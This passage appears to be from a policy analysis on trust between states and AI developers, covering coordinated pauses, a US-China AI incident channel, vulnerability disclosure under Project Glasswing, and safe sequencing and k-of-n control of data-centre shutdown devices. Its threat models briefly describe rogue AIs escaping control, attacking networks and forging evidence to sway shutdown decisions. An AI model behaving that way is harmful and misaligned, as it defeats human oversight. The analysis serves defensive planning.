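Y is making the same calculation about X. If Y also needs to be 60% confident but thinks there is only a 50% chance that X will go ahead, Y will hold back. X will then hold back too if it can guess what Y is thinking. So each needs to know how much the other trusts it, as well as what the other wants.

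### Trusting several partners at once

When several others must all act, the threshold applies to the chance that all of them do. If nine others act independently, each with probability q, that chance is q⁹, which reaches 60% when q is about 94%.

| Others who must all act | Reliability each needs if the threshold is 20% | Reliability each needs if the threshold is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
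| 4 | 67% | 88% |
| 9 | 84% | 94% |

Few governments would believe that a rival is 94% likely to keep a promise, let alone that each of nine rivals is. If the project is designed to succeed with any eight of the nine, each needs to be only about 85% reliable. As with the parts of a project, the required reliability is also lower when the main risk is shared. If the nine will either all act or all hold back, 60% is enough.

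### How to manage with less trust

An incomplete check can provide much of the confidence a partner needs to commit. Suppose X must be 60% confident that Y is honest before committing, and can inspect Y's part first. The inspection wrongly flags 5% of honest partners. The table shows how confident X must be before the inspection for a clean result to raise its confidence to 60%.

| Share of failures the inspection catches | Trust needed beforehand |
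|---|---|
| No inspection | 60% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 70% | 32% |
| 90% | 14% |

An inspection that misses nearly a third of failures still lets X go ahead after a clean result, even if X first thought Y was twice as likely to fail as to deliver. But the inspection has to happen before X installs its devices. If X must install them at the same moment as Y, a later inspection can only reveal what has already gone wrong.

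X could also limit its loss in case its trust proves misplaced. A manual override that disconnected a hijacked device within minutes might cut that loss from 12 to 4, which would lower the threshold to 33%. A compensation fund could in theory have the same effect, but money would do little to make up for losing a power grid in wartime.

Splitting the project into smaller stages reduces the confidence X needs to begin, because X can stop after the first disappointment. Ten equal stages shrink the gain and the loss of each stage in the same proportion, so a single stage considered alone still has a threshold of 60%. But if a reliable partner would complete all ten stages and an unreliable one would fail at the first, X risks 1.2 for the chance of gaining 8, and needs only 1.2 ÷ 9.2, or 13%, confidence to begin. A partner who plans to cheat and is patient would behave well until the last stage,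 so that stage shouldn't carry most of the risk.

### Signals that a cheat wouldn't send

One side can also act to earn the other's trust. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a gesture is reassuring only if an untrustworthy actor would be unlikely to make it. He calls such gestures costly signals, but cost alone isn't enough. Suppose X's cooperation is worth 8 to an honest Y and 12 to a Y that plans to exploit it. Either kind of Y would make a gesture that costs 5, so X would learn nothing from it, and neither would make one that costs 13. The gesture has to cost the exploiter more than it costs the honest state. Giving up invasion forces meets this condition, because a state that hopes to invade loses much more by it than one that doesn't.

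Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, since the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could start again at any time, as it did in 1987. Gorbachev's later gestures were much harder to dismiss. Under a treaty signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, about twice as many as the United States, and let American inspectors watch. A year later he announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw from Eastern Europe 50,000 troops and the 5,000 tanks that would have led an attack on the West.

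Even so, rivals readily discount signals. When the Soviet Union announced a cut of 1.2 million troops in 1956, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. In January 1989, weeks after the announcement about the tanks, the incoming American national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suggested that Gorbachev was trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. It was reasonable to doubt Gorbachev's motives, since the Soviet economy was failing and he may have been giving up what he could no longer afford.

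Most of Gorbachev's doubters changed their minds after he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops. Signals can therefore overcome deep mistrust, but in this case that took more than four years and enormous concessions. The Soviet Union ceased to exist two years later, so other leaders will find little encouragement in his example to make the first concession.

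### A developer that pauses, or lets auditors in

Suppose the AI developer in the running example announces that it will stop training new models for six months. A careless developer might do the same if it had just finished a large training run, was waiting for better chips, or needed its machines to serve customers. It might also hope that its competitors would stop and let it catch up. Publicly calling for a pause is even easier. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That same month he incorporated xAI, which later built such systems.

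A pause would be more convincing if the developer were in the lead and had a new model half trained. The developer could also give up its rented machines for six months, and the cloud company could confirm that other customers were using them. Such a pause would hurt a developer determined to win the race far more than one that cared mostly about safety. A rival state might still suspect that the work had moved to a government laboratory.

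Opening the company to auditors is usually a better signal than a pause, because a developer with something to hide has more to lose from it. It also provides evidence of competence, which a pause doesn't. But an auditor is no threat to a careless company that chooses, pays and can dismiss it, and decides what it sees. Hiring an auditor also doesn't distinguish between the six companies that signed the White House accord, since all of them have promised to do it by the end of December. Competitors would learn more from seeing which of them lets its auditor choose what to examine and publish the result.

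### Parts that could serve as weapons

X may trust Y to install shutdown equipment in Y and still fear what Y could do with the equipment in X, so X needs to estimate that risk separately. In the 60% example, fear of retaliation kept each state from attacking through the devices once both had them. Suppose X now thinks there is a 10% chance that Y would attack through them anyway, doing damage worth 50. The completed project is then worth 3 to X instead of 8, and X's threshold rises from 60% to 80%. At a 20% chance of attack, the completed project is worth −2, and X should refuse even if it is certain that Y will keep its promises.

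Attackers have already targeted equipment of this kind. In 2017, hackers broke into the safety controllers designed to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. People discovered the intrusion because the controllers tripped and stopped the plant. The US Treasury later sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it linked to the attack.

The simplest protection is a shutdown device that only someone in the building can operate. X would have to rely on Y's staff to press the button, but neither state could use the device to attack the other remotely. Alternatively, a remote shutdown could require a key from each state. This would also prevent such attacks, but either state could block a shutdown in an emergency, even one caused by its own rogue AI. The local button looks better for most buildings, because a state whose data centre has been taken over has its own reasons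 to switch it off. The exception is a rogue AI that is harming only the other state.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have started with dialogue, which needs far less trust. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

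China and the United States described their agreement to hold an AI dialogue in similar terms. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says that they would exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House said much the same, but added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's announcement still calls it artificial intelligence. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two militaries are also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, and describes the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement as light on details.

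The United States and China disagree more about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Three days after the summit, a Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, wanted the two countries to discuss rules that would apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

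It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked when it would be held and whether senior officials would attend, but China's foreign ministry referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, but five days later Gilad Abiri's Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due that month.

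The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't match very well. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't mention the incident channel. Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said on the day of the meeting that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI.

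*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) notes that there is also no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

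These gaps matter because sending an alert takes a lot of trust. A government that warns of an escaped model admits that one of its laboratories has lost control, and reveals where it is weak. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have recommended AI safety talks partly because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that recommendation too, which may make them warier of sending alerts. The government receiving an alert has to worry that an attacker could be using the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. An alert would be more believable if it included something an attacker wouldn't want to give away, such as how to recognise and stop the model.

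A channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for getting used to talking before a crisis. The two governments could begin with test messages and reports of minor incidents, which would require little of them and give each a record to judge the other by. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, similarly argues for starting with farm trade, where quick results could build trust for harder subjects such as AI and chips.

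### The dispute over copied models

Accusations of copying make that trust harder to build. They concern distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers often distill their own models, so the complaints are mostly about false accounts and broken terms of service.

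If the accusations are true, they are evidence that some Chinese companies will evade a restriction when it benefits them. They are weaker evidence of whether China's government would keep a treaty, unless it encouraged the copying or could easily have stopped it. American officials may not distinguish between the companies and the government. The dispute also gives them a practical reason to be careful in the dialogue, because some details of how a developer tests its model and blocks suspicious users would help someone copy it.

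However, the copying could make it less risky for the United States to pause first. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, an American pause would slow them down too. If they don't, the copying matters less to the race than the accusers suggest.

China has grievances too. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including limits for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Chinese government might see an American proposal to slow down together as another way for the US to stay ahead.

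### Companies and their own governments

State X's companies have to trust X as well. In part A, the AI developer finds flaws in critical software and the government is supposed to help repair them, but its intelligence services might prefer to keep a few secret and use them for spying. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft's Windows secret for years. Somebody stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a repair in March, after the agency warned the company, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

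A company may also fear that a government will punish it for limiting how its models are used. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. A developer that saw this might hesitate to tell the government about a new capability with military uses.

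The government has doubts about developers too, because it depends on them to report their own accidents. Aviation has a good remedy. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to penalise pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. AI developers could report near misses to a similar body, but there are so few developers that removing the names might not hide which company was involved.

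Foreigners are unlikely to trust a company more than they trust the government that can give it orders. The cloud company may sincerely promise Y that it will never misuse the shutdown devices in its buildings in Y, but X could pass a law or issue a secret order that overrides the promise. Y could insist that its own citizens operate those buildings and hold the only keys, but X might then worry that Y could seize the machines.

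## When a half-finished project is worse than none

Partners who trust each other enough to start a project may still not finish it. A government loses an election, a company runs short of money, or a quarrel about something else ends the talks. What this leaves behind depends on what the finished parts do by themselves:

- **Part of the benefit.** If half the banks in States X and Y install their software repairs, about half of the customers are safer than before.
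- **No benefit.** A register that covers 30% of the chips is below the threshold at which it becomes useful. An unfinished fusion reactor like ITER costs its members a lot of money, but it doesn't put anyone in danger.
- **Harm.** Some finished parts create a danger that the missing part would have controlled. Shutdown devices in every data centre are a threat if nobody has agreed who may use them.

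### The arithmetic of stalling

Suppose the running example is worth 20 to its participants if they finish all four parts. If they finish A, B and C but never agree on D, the rule for ordering a shutdown, they end up 6 worse off than if they had never started. These numbers are invented. If p is the probability of finishing, and stalling after three parts is the only other possibility, starting is worth

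20p − 6(1 − p).

This is positive only if p is greater than 6 ÷ 26, or about 23%. If a failure in any of the four parts left the participants 6 worse off, and the parts succeeded or failed independently, each part would have to be about 69% likely to succeed before the project was worth starting.

The participants could instead redesign the parts so that each is useful alone. The shutdown devices might also serve as emergency cut-offs that protect a building from electrical fires, with controls that only the building's staff can reach. If A, B and C are then worth 1 each, stalling after three parts leaves the participants 3 better off. Starting is worth 20p + 3(1 − p), which is positive however unlikely they are to finish.

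A redesign usually lowers the value of the finished project. If the value falls from 20 to 17, the original design is still better when the participants are more than 75% sure of finishing. The original also gives them a stronger reason to finish, because completing the last part improves their position by 26 (from −6 to 20), compared with 14 (from 3 to 17) under the redesign.

### Rubella in Greece

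Public health has some of the best evidence on unfinished projects, because doctors can count the people harmed. Rubella is usually mild, but catching it in the first three or four months of pregnancy can cause a miscarriage, a stillbirth or congenital rubella syndrome, a group of serious birth defects. *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece* (Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam, 1999) explains how vaccinating only some children had probably led to more babies being born with the syndrome.

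Around 1975, Greek doctors began vaccinating one-year-old boys and girls against measles, mumps and rubella, mostly in private practices. The health ministry classed rubella vaccination as optional, and nobody was responsible for ensuring that enough children got it. Coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s.

A child vaccinated against rubella rarely passes the virus on, so unvaccinated children are exposed to it less often, and many catch it later in life instead. Suppose that without a vaccine, 88 out of 100 girls catch rubella in childhood and become immune, while the other 12 reach adulthood unprotected. Doctors then vaccinate 40 of the 100. If the virus now infects only 35 of the other 60 during childhood, 25 reach adulthood unprotected, about twice as many as before, and the virus is still going around. If doctors vaccinate 95 of the 100, no more than 5 are unprotected and the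 virus has almost nobody left to infect.

The Greek figures fit this explanation. In Athens, 12% of pregnant women were susceptible to rubella in the early 1970s and 36% in 1990–91. The average age of infection was about eight and a half in the early 1960s and 17 in the 1993 epidemic. Doctors reported fewer cases in 1993 than in the 1983 epidemic, but more people aged 15 or over caught the disease. Twenty-five babies were born with confirmed congenital rubella syndrome, or about 25 per 100,000 live births, and at least seven of them died. It was probably the largest outbreak of the syndrome in Greece since 1950.

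Greece had no system for tracking congenital rubella, so doctors must have missed some earlier cases. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues think it unlikely that doctors missed an outbreak as big as this one. Researchers had also predicted from mathematical models that vaccination coverage below 50–60% could eventually do more harm than good.

Each vaccination was good for the child who received it, and the harm fell on other people years later, so no individual doctor would have noticed anything wrong. Some countries avoided the problem by redesigning the project so that each piece helped alone. They vaccinated adolescent girls, which protects each girl directly and hardly affects how the virus spreads, so reaching half of the girls gives roughly half of the benefit.

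### The 2016 polio vaccine switch

The oral polio vaccine contains live but weakened viruses. Where few people are immune, these can spread from child to child and occasionally mutate until they cause paralysis again. The standard vaccine covered all three types of polio. Nobody had found wild type 2 since 1999, but the type 2 virus in the vaccine was causing outbreaks. According to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015), it accounted for more than 97% of the 686 paralysis cases that spreading vaccine viruses had caused since 2006. Health officials therefore decided to remove type 2 from the vaccine.

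Doing this country by country would have been dangerous. Once a country stops using type 2, its newborn children no longer become immune to it in the usual way. If a neighbour still uses the old vaccine, a traveller can carry the weakened virus across the border, where it may spread among these children and regain its strength. The danger grows as more unprotected children are born. So all 155 countries and territories that used the old vaccine agreed to replace it within the same two weeks, from 17 April to 1 May 2016.

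*Monitoring and Validation of the Global Replacement of tOPV with bOPV* (Farrell, Hampton and colleagues, 2017) describes how countries confirmed that they had made the switch. Monitors who had not organised the switch were supposed to visit every vaccine store and the 10% of health facilities most likely to still have tOPV. If they found any in a facility, they would check another 5% of the facilities in that district and, if they found more, all of them. An independent committee in each country reviewed the results before the government reported to the World Health Organization.

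By 8 May every country except Egypt had confirmed that it had stopped, and Egypt followed on 12 May. Monitors visited 99% of national stores, 72% of district stores and 24% of health facilities. They found leftover vials in health facilities in 58 countries, and countries reported removing and disposing of the vials. Only 21 countries sent their final report within two weeks of their own switch, but nearly all had sent it by the end of May. Farrell and colleagues judged the monitoring efficient and effective.

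Molodecky and Sutter (2024), in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, judged the switch as a whole much more harshly, calling it "a failure". In the eight years after the switch, type 2 vaccine viruses spread in 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children, compared with 318 cases in the six years or so before it. The global polio programme spent over $1.8 billion responding to the outbreaks.

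The main problem was the failure to stop outbreaks quickly, not the timing of the switch. Type 2 viruses were already spreading undetected in some places at the time of the switch, and local health workers had to stop the outbreaks while most children were still immune from earlier vaccinations. Pakistan and Syria did this quickly, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo didn't, because their vaccination campaigns were too small, too late or poorly run. By the fourth year, cases had risen from 84 to 544, and the programme's leaders had been slow to see how serious the situation was.

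Health workers needed a live type 2 vaccine to stop the outbreaks, but it could also start new ones among children with no immunity. Of the 26 separate strains that appeared in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 22 came from vaccine used inside the country. Some governments delayed their campaigns to wait for a safer version, which gave the virus more time to spread. There was also too little of the injected vaccine, which contains killed virus and can't cause an outbreak. Leftover vials of live vaccine may have started at least one outbreak, but they played a minor part.

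The tenfold increase in cases somewhat overstates the damage. The old vaccine also directly paralysed around 200 to 400 people a year, and the switch prevented the cases caused by type 2. Nobody knows how many outbreaks there would have been without the switch. But the aim was to end type 2 outbreaks, and the Independent Monitoring Board (2025) reports that the programme missed its 2023 deadline for stopping them and that polio resurged in 2024.

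The monitors had confirmed that nearly every country had withdrawn the vaccine, but nobody had established that each country could stop an outbreak afterwards. Molodecky and Sutter advise the programme to prove that it can stop outbreaks before it withdraws the other two types. They also suggest withdrawing them region by region, starting with the places at least risk. This would bring back some danger from neighbours still using the vaccine, but the first regions would be the best able to handle it, and the others could learn from them.

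### Project Glasswing and the delay before repairs

Part A of the running example closely resembles Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The company gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public, so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

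Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table's May figures come from *Project Glasswing* and from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026), and their first row includes flaws found by the company's other models.

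| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not yet repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired rose from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for a repair tripled. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws not yet repaired, so it makes the process look faster than it is.

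Repairs are limited by how many people are available to confirm that each flaw is real, write a report, and design and test a fix. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 of those 34 were not vulnerabilities. Maintainers had also asked for nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, which left the checking to them instead of Anthropic's reviewers.

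Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 repairs. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Garrity counted the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair. Neither number includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products, so the project has probably led to more repairs than either count. Organisations that repair their own code also tend to be faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

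Even a finished repair can be dangerous for a while, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the repair "a roadmap to the bug" for anyone who wants to attack machines that don't have it yet. They gave Mythos Preview recent repairs to Firefox and to the core of Microsoft Windows, and it produced eight working attacks on each, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Each Windows attack took under six hours and cost about $2,000, whereas this work used to take people days or weeks.

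Many organisations can't install a repair that quickly. They have to test it first in case it crashes their systems, and they may have to shut something down to install it. The Decoder lists industrial control systems and medical devices among the equipment at greatest risk.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a program with a secret flaw, and there is a 10% chance that attackers will discover it on their own and break into all of them. The expected number of break-ins is 100. If the maker publishes a repair, there is an 80% chance that attackers will use it to build an attack, but they can break into only the hospitals that haven't installed it. Publishing reduces the expected number of break-ins only if more than 87.5% of the hospitals install the repair in time. Below that level, a half-finished rollout does more harm than good, even though every hospital that installs the repair is safer.

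But keeping quiet is becoming more dangerous too. If attackers have their own AI models and their chance of finding an unpublished flaw rises to 40%, publishing is better as long as more than half of the hospitals install the repair in time. Axios noted in June that some openly available models were already finding flaws about as well as Mythos Preview. A flaw is also harder to keep secret while people work on a repair. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so projects need to release repairs faster.

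The software industry usually waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a repair becomes available. That schedule assumes attackers need weeks to work out an attack from a repair. For part A, X and Y would do better to agree on who receives each repair first, and to have the slowest essential operators ready to install it on the day it comes out. If X's power grid can update in a week and Y's needs three months, publishing after a week would give X's hackers, or anyone else's, a way into Y's grid.

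### When only some developers pause

An incomplete pause in AI development might also be harmful, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. This argument usually relies on two premises: that leadership would pass to somebody more reckless, and that computing power would pile up during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ended.

Simple arithmetic helps test the premise about leadership. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it carries on, and a careless rival has a 20% chance. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is 24%. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total drops to 20%. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the rival's risk by more than four percentage points.

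If a careful developer pauses alone, its customers, best engineers and rented chips might all move to a rival. It might no longer have models advanced enough to do useful safety research that the rival could have copied. It would also have less to offer projects like Glasswing. On the other hand, a rival that no longer feels chased has less reason to cut corners, which was Critch's point about races. The careful developer could also keep its chips and use them for safety research. And it loses its lead only if the pause is longer than the lead. If American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as Finke estimates, they could all pause for three months and still be ahead, but a single American company probably has much closer rivals at home.

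Chip factories keep working during a pause in AI development. If the number of AI chips doubles every year, a developer that waits for a year can then train a model on twice as many. It might make up most of the lost progress in one jump, which would give everyone less time to notice problems than a series of smaller steps would.

This is a better argument against a full pause than against a partial one, because in a partial pause the other developers would use the chips. Even in a full pause, companies might order fewer chips if they weren't allowed to train with them. Developers would also have had a year for safety research, and they could use the results even if progress then caught up. Under a treaty like the one Finke examines, an international organisation could also end the pause gradually, raising the limit on training in steps and testing the new models at each one.

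Acting alone can also change what others do. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's, which began as one company's voluntary policy, became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is some evidence that restraint can spread, although none of those companies had to stop training for long. An actual pause would be far more expensive, and competitors might take advantage of it rather than follow.

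The argument is therefore strongest against a long pause by one careful leader with a reckless rival close behind, especially if the rival can rent the leader's machines. It is much weaker against a short pause, or one by most of the leading developers. It also doesn't settle what a developer should do with a model that is too dangerous to continue with. If the careful developer's risk were 30%, stopping would cut the total risk from 44% to 20%, and its rival would have to become far more dangerous to cancel that out.

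### Switches without a rule

In the running example, the worst place to stop is between parts C and D. Suppose engineers have fitted working shutdown devices in every large data centre in X and Y, and then the talks over who may use them collapse. A few months later, a rogue AI starts attacking X's telephone networks from one of the cloud company's buildings in Y. X orders the company to shut the building down, but Y forbids it because a hospital system runs on the same machines. The attack continues while the company's lawyers argue, so the devices have provided almost none of the safety that people paid for.

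The off-switch devices could still serve as weapons, and without an agreed rule for their use, neither state can tell a legitimate shutdown from an attack. People may also neglect other precautions because they assume the off switch will work.

Doing the same parts in a different order would avoid most of this. Suppose A, B and C are certain to succeed but D has only a 15% chance. Ignoring any value A and B have on their own, a project that leaves D until last is worth 0.15 × 20 − 0.85 × 6, or −2.1. If the states negotiate D first and give up when it fails, they lose very little, and the project is worth about 3. The states should therefore settle the most doubtful part before they build anything that would be dangerous without it.

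### Putting the parts in a safe order

The order below would leave X and Y in a tolerable position whichever step they stopped at. It splits part C into separate steps for fitting the devices and making them usable.

| Step | What is left if the project stops here |
|---|---|
| 1. Install the software repairs (A) | Safer software |
| 2. Sign the rule on shutdowns, to take effect when the equipment works (D) | A rule with nothing to apply it to |
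| 3. Complete the registers of data centres (B) | A useful record, though also a list of targets |
| 4. Fit the devices without a component they need (C) | Some wasted money and harmless hardware |
| 5. Supply the missing component in both states on the same day (C) | The finished project |

Only the last step has to be simultaneous. The polio switch shows that very many governments can act together when the task is simple and has a fixed date, but one or two may be late. Egypt's delay of 11 days did no obvious harm. With shutdown devices, the same delay could leave only one state's data centres exposed, so it would be safer if the devices couldn't work in either state until inspectors had confirmed that both were ready. As in the polio switch, the inspectors shouldn't be the people who did the work. The states should also practise dealing with a faulty or hijacked device before the devices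 are activated, since the polio programme's worst failure came after the switch.

Some steps will go wrong anyway, so it is worth spending resources on a way to reverse the project. If the participants could remove or permanently disable the devices at a loss of 1, they would lose 1 instead of 6 by stalling after three parts, and the original project would be worth starting with a 5% chance of completion. The polio programme was less able to reverse course. It had countries destroy the old vaccine, which made sense as a way to prevent accidents, but its stockpile of type 2 vaccine was then too small when the outbreaks grew.

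Money for the last part should be available before the first part begins. Once A, B and C are finished under the original design, the other participants would gain 26 from an agreement on D, and whichever state hasn't signed can demand a large share of that. If the other participants had agreed on a fixed payment at the start and set the money aside, that state would have less room to raise its price. The same fund could pay for removing the devices if the states hadn't signed by a certain date. A state that cared more about controlling its data centres than about the money might still refuse to sign.

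A rule for equipment that nobody has used may be hard to negotiate, so the trial of one device in each state should come before the talks on D. Engineers should disconnect both devices after the trial. If the talks then failed, X and Y would have two buildings to repair instead of hundreds.

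## Who decides once the parts are in place

Once X and Y have signed the shutdown rule and activated the devices, they have to run the system together for years. They will face four kinds of decisions, each of which needs to be made by different people and at a different speed.

| Decision | Example | Who might make it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the plan | Lowering the size at which a data centre has to register | Both governments | Months |
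| Judging that a danger exists | Deciding whether strange traffic from a building in Y comes from a rogue AI | Technical experts | Minutes or hours |
| Ordering action | Telling the cloud company to shut the building down | A few officials from both states | Minutes |
| Dissolving the arrangement | Withdrawing and removing the devices | Either government, after giving notice | Months |

It helps to have one group judge the evidence and another give the orders. If an expert's finding automatically shut down a building, governments would pressure the experts, and if officials assessed the evidence themselves, they might see whatever suited their country. But the two groups still have to talk. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Paula Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican minister, and Rebecca Finlay complain that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who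 negotiate about them have no structured way to talk, and call for a formal channel from the UN's scientific panel on AI into the negotiations. X and Y would need a much faster channel.

A state that gives up its veto over one decision can sometimes regain it by blocking another. Rulings at the World Trade Organization take effect unless every member objects, so the losing state can't block them. But every member has to consent to the appointment of appeal judges. The United States, unhappy with how the judges were interpreting the rules, blocked all new appointments from 2017 while remaining a member. By December 2019, the appeals body no longer had the three judges it needs to hear a case.

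### Approval by k of n

A common way to share the power to act is to give it to n people and require at least k of them to approve. If each approves independently with probability p, the chance that an order passes is

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Suppose there are seven holders, and each approves a justified shutdown 90% of the time and a mistaken one 5% of the time.

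| Approvals needed, out of 7 | Justified shutdowns that pass | Mistaken shutdowns that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 30% |
| 2 | Nearly 100% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 6 | 85% | Almost none |
| 7 | 48% | Almost none |

Requiring four of seven holders to approve a shutdown works far better than relying on any single holder, both for blocking mistaken shutdowns and for approving justified ones. A mistaken shutdown passes only if four people make the same mistake, and a justified one fails only if four refuse it. The rule also works fairly well when some holders are absent. If two can't be reached in time, at least four of the remaining five will still approve a justified shutdown 92% of the time.

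All of this depends on the holders deciding independently. If four of the seven always vote together, the other three can neither pass an order nor stop one. Mistaken shutdowns then pass 5% of the time and justified ones 90%, the same as if one person decided. A bloc of three has a smaller effect, but it still raises the chance that a mistaken shutdown passes from 0.02% to 0.9%.

Shared information can be just as harmful. Suppose that in 2% of mistaken shutdown requests, all seven holders see the same convincing but false evidence and approve. About 2% of mistaken requests then pass, and requiring all seven approvals barely lowers that figure. A rogue AI that was good at hacking might be able to forge such evidence or suppress real evidence. It would therefore be worth giving some holders their own experts and data sources, even if this slowed them down.

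In the running example, the holders will almost certainly vote in blocs. If X and Y each appoint three holders and jointly choose a seventh, each state's holders effectively cast one vote, and the seventh holder decides whenever the states disagree. With the same error rates, a four-of-seven rule now approves 97% of justified shutdowns and 0.7% of mistaken ones. If each state has a veto, the figures fall to 81% and 0.25%. The 81% is optimistic because it assumes that Y would approve a justified shutdown of its own data centre as readily as one of X's.

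X and Y could set different thresholds for short and long shutdowns. Any two holders might be able to cut a building's power for an hour, while extending the cut would take four. But two holders from X could then order one cut after another, so the rule would have to limit repeats or require the two to come from different states. And if only staff in the building can press the button, as seemed best for most buildings, Y's staff can still ignore a vote, so X has to rely on Y to do what it promised under the voting rule.

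### The Baruch Plan

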